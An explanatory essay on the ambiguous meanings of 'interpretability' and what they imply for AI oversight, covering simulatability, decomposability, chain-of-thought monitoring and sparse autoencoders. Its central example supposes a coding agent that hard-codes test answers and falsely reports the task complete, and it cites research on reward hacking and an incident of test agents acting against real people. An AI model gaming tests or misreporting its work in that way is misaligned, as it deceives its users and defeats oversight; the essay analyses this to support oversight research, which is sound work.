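# The ambiguity of "interpretability" and what it does to claims about AI oversight

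## The meanings of interpretability and the tasks of oversight

Machine-learning researchers use "interpretability" to mean several different ways of understanding an AI system. Some call a system interpretable when a person can predict what it will do. Others mean that a person can state what its internal parts mean, that someone can explain its outputs afterwards, that an account of its workings matches its actual computation, or that an observer can tell when it misbehaves. A system can have one of these properties without having the others.

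The differences matter most for oversight, which means detecting undesired behaviour or properties of an AI system and being able to act on what one detects. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, opens by tracing many of the potential risks of advanced AI agents to their opacity. This view leads easily to the common argument that we can oversee a model because it is interpretable. Anyone who argues this way claims that the model has some property, that the property gives an overseer useful evidence, and that the overseer can act on that evidence in time. Nobody can check the first claim until the speaker names the property, and the second may hold for one property and fail for another. If the speaker switches from one property to another partway through the argument, the conclusion does not follow, a mistake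 logicians call equivocation.

### Models, weights, activations and chains of thought

A model, in this context, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In the simplest setting, supervised learning, a developer starts with a large collection of inputs paired with correct outputs, such as CT scans, each with a label recording whether the patient had a tumour. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to the labels. The developer then tests the model on pairs kept out of training, and the share it gets right is its test accuracy.

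Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies another simple operation and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with the input. Someone with access to both can inspect every number and still not understand what the network is computing, because a large model has billions of weights and none comes with a description.

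A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next fragment of text. A program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train many recent models to write out reasoning before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. An agent is a language model that a program connects to tools, so it can run commands, edit files and respond to the results over many steps.

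A chain of thought is not a record of the model's computation, but text which that computation produces, just as it produces the answer. The model takes its earlier text as input when it continues, so the text can influence what follows, but it takes evidence to establish whether the text reflects the process behind the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank what an observer might see by its distance from the computation. The activations are closest, followed by the raw reasoning text, a processed version that the provider releases in its place, and finally the explanation shown to the user. Information can be lost at every step. A provider's summary may leave out the hedging and backtracking from which a reader could have judged how sure the reasoning was, and it may look more coherent than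 the original.

### Lipton's account of the word

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), an early and much-cited attempt to sort out the terminology, predates today's language models. Lipton noticed that researchers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the term. He concluded from the literature that the word had no agreed technical meaning, not even an unwritten one, and that researchers were using it for more than one thing.

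Lipton first asked why people want interpretability. Computing test accuracy requires only the model's predictions and the correct labels, so anyone who asks for more must care about something the score leaves out. He attributed this demand to a mismatch between what training optimizes and the real-world consequences of errors. One of his examples is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. This was correct in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives a simpler example. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of pictures, an image classifier may learn to label every orange object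 a basketball, and it will still score well on pictures kept out of training.

Lipton found that researchers had different motives for wanting interpretability. Some wanted to trust a model. Trust could mean confidence that the model performs well, which a good enough test score supplies without interpretability, or a feeling of ease, which a person may have for no good reason. Others hoped to find causes in data where the model had learned only correlations, or to know whether a model would still work when conditions changed. Others wanted information that would help a human decision-maker, such as similar past cases to compare when making a diagnosis. And some wanted assurance of fairness. A hiring algorithm should take account of ethics and law as well as productivity, but nobody knows how to express ethics and law as a number to optimize.

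Lipton then divided the proposed remedies into two families, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, and he distinguished three levels of it. The first, simulatability, means that a person can hold the whole model in mind and step through its calculation. The second, decomposability, means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third concerns the training algorithm. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single solution, but no comparable guarantee exists for deep neural networks. Post-hoc explanation covers whatever one can extract from a finished model without necessarily showing how it works, such as a verbal justification, a picture that highlights the influential parts of an image, or a list of similar examples.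 Lipton warned that the boundary between the families is not absolute.

Arguments about oversight rightly make little use of the transparency of the training algorithm. A proof that training will converge gives some confidence in the procedure, but an overseer can't use it to predict what the finished model will do with a particular request.

The taxonomy casts doubt on the popular belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. The belief is true in one sense, because the training algorithms for linear models are better understood, but it is doubtful in two others. No one can step through a linear model with thousands of inputs. To match a neural network's accuracy, a linear model also often needs inputs that engineers have transformed so heavily that the individual weights no longer mean anything to a reader, whereas a neural network usually works on raw or nearly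 raw inputs, which keep their ordinary meaning. Lipton similarly observed that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. They explain their decisions afterwards, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

He recommended only that anyone who calls a model interpretable define the term, and that anyone who offers post-hoc explanations state their purpose and show that the explanations achieve it.

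### What the taxonomy lacks

Lipton chose to consider only supervised learning, in which a model takes an input and returns a prediction. The natural worry about such a model is that its prediction is wrong or rests on a bad reason. An agent that works for hours on someone's computer might also be doing something its user would forbid, and Lipton's taxonomy has no category for that worry. The taxonomy also lacks a test of whether an explanation is true of the model. Lipton warned that developers might, deliberately or not, optimize a system to give plausible but misleading explanations. He did not propose a way to tell these explanations from the rest.

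Li and colleagues treat these as two separate questions with separate evidence. The first is whether the reasoning text reflects the internal computation. Researchers test this by examining the activations with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one property from them, and then intervening on the activations to see whether the output changes. The second is whether a monitor can detect the behaviour of interest. Researchers test this by measuring the monitor's accuracy on cases that nobody used to develop it and comparing that with a baseline, such as always giving the most common answer. A researcher could carry out either test without the other.

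*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also measures faithfulness and monitorability separately, but it distinguishes them differently. It assumes that the computation behind an answer cannot be observed directly, so it tests faithfulness through behaviour: a predictor sees the model's answer and chain of thought on one input and has to predict the model's answer on a similar input. This is close to what Lipton's successors would call a test of simulatability, so a reader who sees "faithfulness" in a results table still has to check how it was measured.

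Ten more years of work have not settled what "interpretability" means. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a proposal for describing how explanation methods work, reviews the relation between interpretability and explainability and finds no consensus. Some authors hold that an interpretable model is explainable by default, some hold the reverse, and some use the two words interchangeably. Zhong defines interpretability in general as the degree to which an observer can make sense of something, whether an event, a model or someone's account of one. He then adds five narrower capacities, four of which are called interpretability: that of the data, that of the model, the post-hoc kind, and that of the explanation itself, meaning how well its recipient understands it. He notes that none of the five guarantees that an explanation is faithful to the model, causally valid or useful to anyone. A developer could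 therefore claim interpretability in four of Zhong's senses without showing that its explanations have any of these properties, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

### Oversight and its tasks

"Oversight" is also ambiguous. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses it to mean the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more demandingly, requiring people to monitor the system and also intervene when needed. To do that, they need enough understanding to recognize when to intervene and enough control to act. The requirement to intervene is worth keeping, because few would say that a night watchman who sees a fire but can't call for help is overseeing the building.

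The overseer is the person or institution that has to judge and act. A monitor is a person or program that reads the evidence and flags possible problems. Five oversight tasks recur, and they differ in when the overseer looks and what the overseer looks at.

Auditing takes place before deployment. A developer or outside examiner has access to the model, some time and a free choice of tests. They want to know how the model is likely to behave in situations it has not yet faced. Monitoring takes place during use, on real activity, and often has to be quick enough to stop an action before it does harm. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning text.

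Investigation means finding out what happened and why after something has gone wrong. UK AISI had to investigate an incident of its own in 2026, when agents in a test of hacking ability took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest tests of this kind, tightened the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of test runs and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

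Reviewing a single decision is a narrower job. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist checks an AI-generated report on one patient and corrects it if it is wrong. They distinguish this from monitoring a system's performance over many patients in order to retrain it. Judging open-ended work is harder, because long texts and large programs often have no single correct answer to compare them with. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that agents produce intermediate steps and results faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

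*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides the practices of people who oversee agents differently, into post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering. Its auditing happens after the agent has acted, whereas AISI's happens before the model is deployed, so even the word "audit" is ambiguous unless the timing is specified.

### A coding agent that hard-codes its answers

An example shows how much these properties differ. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a function that takes a whole number *n* and returns the *n*th prime number. The agent can see two tests, which require the function to return 29 for the input 10 and 97 for the input 25. It writes a function that returns those two values for those two inputs and 0 for everything else. The agent then tells the developer that it has implemented the function and that all tests pass. The tests do pass, but for the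 input 11 the function returns 0 instead of 31, the eleventh prime.

Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the system satisfies the measure of success but misses its purpose. It is Lipton's mismatch again, with passing tests in place of test accuracy. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this variety visible-test overfitting and lists it among the behaviours of coding agents. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, recommends exposing it by slightly changing the special-cased input. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes an experiment on the same behaviour. The agent works in a directory that contains the problem, a file for its solution and a set of test cases. The researchers hold back a random 30% of the original cases, up to ten, and do not tell the agent that these exist.

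The trick is easy to spot in a three-line function, but larger programs leave more room for it. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' results on visible tests of single features with those on hidden tests that combine features. The 90th-percentile gap between the two widens by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code.

Each of the five properties puts a different question to the prime-number agent:

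1. Simulatability: could a person have predicted that the model would hard-code these answers, or retrace the calculation that led it to do so? Predicting the finished function is trivial. Predicting the model that wrote it is another matter.
2. Decomposability: do the model's internal parts have meanings that a person can state? Perhaps some pattern of activations stands for "expected value in a test".
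3. Post-hoc explanation: can someone, or the model itself, give an account afterwards of why the two branches are there? "I dealt with the specified cases first" might satisfy a busy developer. How convincing an account is to people, true or not, is its plausibility.
4. Mechanistic faithfulness: does the account match the computation that produced the code? It does not if the model simply copied both numbers from the test file and the chain of thought describes a search for primes.
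5. Monitorability: can a particular monitor, with particular evidence, detect the hard-coding better than a baseline? One that reads the code probably can. One that sees only the test results has nothing to go on.

The answers may differ. A monitor may catch the hard-coding by reading a remark in the agent's chain of thought about just making the tests pass, even though nobody has shown that the remark reflects the model's computation. *TestJack* accepts such remarks only as supporting evidence of intent. Running the function on the input 11 is a better check and requires no understanding of the model.

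## Simulatability: retracing or predicting the model

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can retrace a model's calculation or correctly predict its outputs, and these are different abilities. A bank clerk with a printed scoring sheet can retrace an applicant's credit score line by line. A colleague without the sheet may predict most scores correctly after years of seeing them. Neither necessarily knows whether the applicant would pass after paying off one credit card. Researchers treat the ability to predict how an output changes when the input changes as a third meaning of the term.

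Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the two kinds of prediction into experimental tasks. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and says what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Many later experiments use a variant in which the researcher changes the input and the person predicts the new output.

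### Retracing and the size of the model

Lipton meant retracing, and he added that it should take only a reasonable time. He noted that this requirement can apply to either the size of the whole model or the amount of work in a single prediction.

A decision tree can be easy to retrace for one input even when its overall behavior is hard to predict. It asks a yes-or-no question at each node, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above 150, and the answer determines the next question. A full tree of depth 10 has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decision nodes, but each patient passes through only 10 of them. At depth 20, there are 1,048,575 nodes, and each patient passes through 20. A doctor could follow one patient through the larger tree in a few minutes and still not know how it handles patients in general.

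Lipton concluded that no class of model is simulatable by nature. "Reasonable time" is vague, but human capacity is so limited that plausible limits differ by only a few orders of magnitude, and models of any class can grow well past them. A linear model with thousands of inputs, a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to retrace than a small neural network.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to retrace the computations of decision trees, logistic regression models (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and neural networks with a single hidden layer of three nodes. They trained the models on artificial data so that nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. Participants worked through a model's arithmetic on a form and gave its yes-or-no answer. The researchers then changed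 one input and asked for the new answer, showing the earlier working but leaving no blanks for redoing it.

| Model | Correct when retracing | Correct after the input changed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 of 930 (77%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 of 930 (64%) | 579 of 930 (62%) |
| Neural network | 556 of 930 (60%) | 499 of 930 (54%) |

Guessing would get about half of these right, so people who had just worked through a tiny neural network could barely predict the effect of changing one number. Accuracy also fell as the number of operations rose, which fits Lipton's emphasis on size. Slack and colleagues illustrate the use of both abilities with a defence lawyer whose client has received a computer-generated risk score. The lawyer may want to check the score by retracing its calculation, and to argue that a small change in the client's circumstances would have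 altered it.

Nobody can retrace a large language model in this way, so for such models simulatability can only mean prediction. A network with a billion weights typically needs about a billion multiplications for each fragment of text, which would take a person almost 32 years at one per second.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

The obvious measure of simulatability, the share of a model's outputs that a person predicts correctly, is misleading because a person can score well by solving the problem themselves. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, someone who knows all the answers can predict 90% of its outputs without knowing anything about the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) therefore uses equal numbers of cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures how often people predict a language model correctly from its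 explanation, but not how often they would have done so without the explanation.

Simulatability gain supplies that comparison. It is the accuracy of predictions with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain that was possible and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

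Suppose a predictor gets 70 cases out of 100 right without the explanation and 79 with it. The gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 30%. A predictor who goes from 90 to 93 gains 3 points but has the same NSG, because only 10 points were available. An NSG of zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative value means it misled the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues gave 18 language models short profiles from seven datasets, such as a description of a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. A second language model, the predictor, saw the profile and the answer, then predicted the first model's answer for another real case that differed in at most two features. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. Averaged over five predictors, the explanations raised accuracy for the model Qwen 3 32B from 71.18% to 81.44%, which is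 35.6% of the possible improvement (the NSG). Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Even a perfect explanation could not have brought these figures to 100%, because language models do not always give the same answer to the same question. If a model answers yes to a question 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time. The researchers asked Qwen 3 32B the same questions repeatedly and estimated that its NSG could not exceed 77.8%.

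NSG scores explanations, and it can fall while the model itself becomes easier to predict. This happened in *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains language models to behave consistently with the rules they state. Training the behaviour raised the accuracy of predictors who were not shown the stated rule from 73.0% to 78.5%. The model had become more simulatable in the ordinary sense, but this pushed NSG down because the explanation could now add less to predictors' accuracy.

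The score also depends on the predictor. In the experiments of Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor by 11.9 points, from 65.0% to 76.9%. Gemini 3 Flash started at 79.4% and gained only 4.8 points. A language model's predictions may also have little to do with the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave predictors only the task and the names of the possible answers, and on several datasets they scored above 70%. The model being predicted was right in half the cases, so always giving the correct answer would have scored 50%. The predictors must therefore have reproduced at least 40% of the model's mistakes.

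Adding explanations changed these predictions only slightly. In a task of telling dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method described the model's concept of a dentist with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods scored 71.2% on average. When the researchers replaced the profession names with labels such as "Class_0", the best-scoring explanation merely revealed which profession each label stood for. A high score from a language model is weak evidence that an explanation would help a person, though Poché and colleagues do not conclude that the predictors ignored the explanations.

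The evidence from people is less encouraging than most of the results from language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When participants saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up. The sample is small, but explanations that make an overseer much more confident and hardly more accurate may do more harm than good.

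### Does predicting a model help people catch its mistakes?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, publishing their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either eight features or only two, floor area and number of bathrooms. Participants saw either the model's weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so differences between the groups came only from how the model was presented.

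The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one of which had no model. Participants in the other four guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, its price was far too high. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, and they measured how far participants' estimates were from the model's prediction.

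People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its prices best, by a wide margin (*t*(994) = −12.06, *p* < 0.001). On the three-bathroom apartment, however, people who saw weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not (*F*(1, 994) = 8.81, *p* = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results. On ordinary apartments, most people would have done better to follow the model, but those who saw the two-feature model's weights followed their model no more closely than those who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions.

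The researchers compared groups, not individuals, so their results don't show that people who predict the model well are worse at catching its mistakes. The people who saw weights also included those given all eight, who predicted the model worst. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, avoids this mixture because it used only the two-feature model. People who saw its weights again corrected the mistake less (*t*(393) = −3.65, *p* < 0.001). This display had made the model easiest to predict earlier, although this time the researchers did not ask people to predict the model first.

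Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference disappeared. They also suspect that predicting the model well made people's own estimates somewhat worse in the first two experiments. People who knew the model well had just written down its inflated price as their prediction, and that figure stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights then made no difference to how well they corrected the mistake (*p* = 0.847).

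The weights did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the model and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms. This would have been much harder with a black box. Being able to reason about the whole model helped people with time to look for its weaknesses, but not people judging one apartment after another. The participants were laypeople, so trained specialists might do better, and the study used a simple model in a single domain.

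### Predictive gain as evidence of faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues call NSG a measure of faithfulness, and *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* also reports it as faithfulness. To infer from a high score that the explanations describe how the model reached its answers, one must assume that they help because they state the criteria the model actually used, and that false explanations would have helped less.

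A false explanation can still let people predict a model's outputs perfectly. Suppose a program multiplies small numbers by looking up the products in a stored table, but the explanation describes repeated addition. Anyone who believes the explanation will predict every answer correctly but be wrong about how the program produces it. Hong and Roth, who used a similar test, therefore make no claim about faithfulness. They point out that an explanation can improve predictions while being merely persuasive.

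Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. An explanation that fails this test is suspect, but it can pass and still be unfaithful. They defend the measure partly on practical grounds, since nobody has the true explanation to compare with the stated one. Older tests plant a misleading hint and check whether the model admits to using it, but capable models fall for such hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to measure. They add that established methods such as LIME and SHAP, which approximate a complex model near one input with a simple one, also rely on how well the approximation predicts the original.

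To test the objection that any sensible explanation might help, they also replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, NSG was 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with the replacements. The models' own explanations gave a higher NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

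This is reasonable evidence that models' explanations contain something an outsider doesn't know. But the borrowed explanations scored roughly nine-tenths as high, and the models that wrote them had no access to the computation they were supposedly explaining. The models may reason alike, so a borrowed explanation could be true of both. NSG cannot distinguish a true explanation from a plausible story that happens to predict well, but an experiment that intervenes on the computation might.

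The average also hides bad failures. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

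### Predicting a system more capable than its overseer

A chess player cannot predict every move of a stronger opponent, because if she could, she could play those moves herself and would be just as strong. The same holds for any task in which predicting the output amounts to producing it. If the opponent is a computer program, she could in principle retrace its calculation by hand, but her time would run out before she finished. She may well recognize a brilliant move, but only after it has been played, since checking a move is often easier than finding it.

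She can still predict that her opponent will win, and that the opponent will make only legal moves and will not give away a queen for nothing. She can predict these kinds of move because she knows what the opponent wants and how good the opponent is at getting it.

Overseers mostly need this sort of prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that listing every output for every possible input is usually infeasible. One might check a self-driving car against a specific list of dangerous sensor readings, or check a general property, such as safe urban driving, without an exhaustive list. Likewise, the overseer of a coding agent does not have to foresee the program it will write. It would be enough to foresee whether the agent will hard-code the answers to the tests or delete files it has no permission to touch. Lipton similarly suggested that trust may depend on which cases a model gets right as well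 as how many. If the model fails on cases that people find easy, human supervision remains worthwhile.

Even these broader predictions can fail, because an overseer, unlike the chess player, may not know the goal of the agent she is predicting. If training has taught a coding agent to pass the visible tests, someone who assumes it is trying to write a correct program will predict the wrong kind of behaviour. A more skilled agent is more likely to achieve its goal, but this helps the overseer predict the outcome only if she knows what the goal is.

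Rare behaviour is also hard to score. If an agent hard-codes its answers in 2 tasks out of 100, a person who always predicts that it won't is right 98% of the time but never catches it. A perfect explanation would raise accuracy by only 2 points, and the resulting NSG of 100% would rest on two cases. A more informative score would count the hard-coded programs a person foresaw and the honest ones they wrongly suspected. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average such as NSG may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Their main results also come from yes-or-no questions in settings where the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they consider extending the measure to free text an open problem.

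## Decomposability: whether each part has a meaning

Decomposability is the degree to which each input, parameter or internal part of a model has a meaning that a person can state. A decision tree can be fully decomposable, because each node tests a simple condition. Size matters less for decomposability than for simulatability, because even in a tree with a million nodes, a person can state what any one node tests.

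In a linear model, the parts are the inputs and their weights. Lipton describes a weight as the strength of the association between an input and the output, which makes sense only if the input means something. He also warns that weights can seem intuitive and still be fragile. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

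### A weight that changes its sign

Suppose researchers follow 2,000 people through a winter and count the cases of flu. Old people catch it more often, and most of them have had the vaccine.

| Group | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Young people | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

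Vaccination halves the risk of flu in each age group, but vaccinated people have a higher flu rate overall because 800 of the 1,000 vaccinated people are old. In a linear model with vaccination as the only input, the best-fitting weight on vaccination is +1.2 percentage points. Adding age as a second input changes that weight to −6 points, the average of the 10-point drop among the old and the 2-point drop among the young.

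Both weights are correct. One reflects the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people overall, and the other reflects the difference between those of the same age. But it would be a mistake to read the +1.2 as "the vaccine causes flu". A part's apparent meaning depends on which other parts the model includes, even when the model has only two parts.

### Neurons and superposition

The obvious parts of a neural network are its neurons, each of which contributes one number to a layer's activations. Some have clear meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, recounts how researchers in the 2010s inspected text-processing networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. But a single neuron often responds strongly to several things that a person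 would consider unrelated. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An observer can learn little from its activity, just as a driver can learn little from a dashboard light that comes on for both low oil and an open door.

The leading explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern across several neurons, and letting the patterns overlap. Two neurons and three concepts are enough to show how this works. Treat the two activations as coordinates on a sheet of paper, and let the concepts point in directions 120 degrees apart:

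- A is (1, 0)
- B is (−0.5, 0.87)
- C is (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding the products. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Many networks set negative numbers to zero, which leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 for both A and B and −1 for C. Setting the negative reading to zero correctly leaves A and B, though each reading is half as strong as it would be if that concept were present alone. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and every reading is zero.

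The scheme therefore works as long as few concepts are present at once. This is usually the case, because most sentences have nothing to do with Paris, prime numbers or divorce law. But neither neuron has a single meaning, because the first responds to all three concepts and the second rises for B and falls for C. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

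Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own, so a shortage of neurons can't be the only cause.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, then neurons are the wrong parts to label, and researchers have to find the directions first. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They call these directions features, a word that elsewhere in machine learning means a model's inputs. The procedure has five steps:

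1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record its activations at one place in the network. Each fragment of text yields a list of numbers, *h*.
2. An encoder turns *h* into a much longer list *z*, with one number for each feature: *z* = σ(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ). The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero and leaves none of them negative.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from *z*: *ĥ* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d. Each column of *W*_d is the direction of one feature.
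4. Training adjusts both sets of weights to make ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁ as small as possible. The first term is the error in rebuilding *h*. The second is the sum of the numbers in *z*, which discourages the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the second term and simply keep the *k* largest numbers.
5. A person, or more often a language model, looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

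Only the last step involves meaning. Training favours sparse, accurate reconstruction, and researchers hope the directions that achieve this are the ones the model itself uses.

Labelling every identified feature is not enough to understand a system, because the labels may be wrong, the list of features may be incomplete, and the features may combine in ways the labels don't show.

### Wrong labels

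A feature's label can fit the examples that suggested it but fail on others. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but stays inactive on the word "short", because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. Researchers find such failures by comparing the feature with a probe for the same concept. The survey suggests that a probe may be more reliable if an overseer already knows which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder is more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

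In the standard test of a label, a language model uses the label to predict which texts will activate the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a good score proves by comparing ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that kept some weights at or near their random starting values. In the mildest version, each feature's direction could move during training, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point.

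| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations (1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from its label | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An allowance of 37 degrees leaves room for learning, and stricter versions did worse. With directions fixed entirely at random, the score for rebuilding activations fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts to about 0.6, so training the directions does help. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. But if a partly random list scores nearly as well, a high score is weak evidence that the model uses the concept named on the label. They add that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance.

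### Incomplete lists

If a model had one true list of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on it should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting values. For the language model Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one autoencoder had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unshared features had labels that predicted their activity well, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses features that a person could have understood.

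In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account of the disagreement. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features returned either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often, and their labels more often described surface details such as word fragments. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still damaged the model's predictions much less.

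The unstable features also lay in much the same region of the activation space from run to run, though the individual directions differed. Two surveyors can similarly map the same field, one measuring north and east and the other northeast and northwest, without either pair of directions being the true one. This overlap between runs makes it less worrying that individual features fail to reappear. It is less reassuring to an overseer looking for something rare, because a feature with little effect on average can still matter greatly in one conversation out of a million.

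Nobody has the correct list of directions for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time and some much more common than others. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. Real activations differ from these artificial ones, so the percentages may not apply to them, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the directions they were made from.

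Researchers can also test what a list of features leaves out by making the model run on it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that reconstruct the output of one type of component in every layer. When researchers replaced those components in an 18-layer model with the reconstructions, the model's most likely next fragment of text stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. They could reproduce the original activations exactly on a particular prompt, but only by reusing other parts of the original computation and adding unlabeled correction terms for whatever the features had missed.

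### Combinations the labels do not show

Suppose a burglar alarm has two parts, correctly labeled "door open" and "system armed". To learn whether the siren sounds when both are on or when either is, one has to look at the wiring, because the labels don't show it. In a neural network the weights are the wiring, and there are normally far too many to follow.

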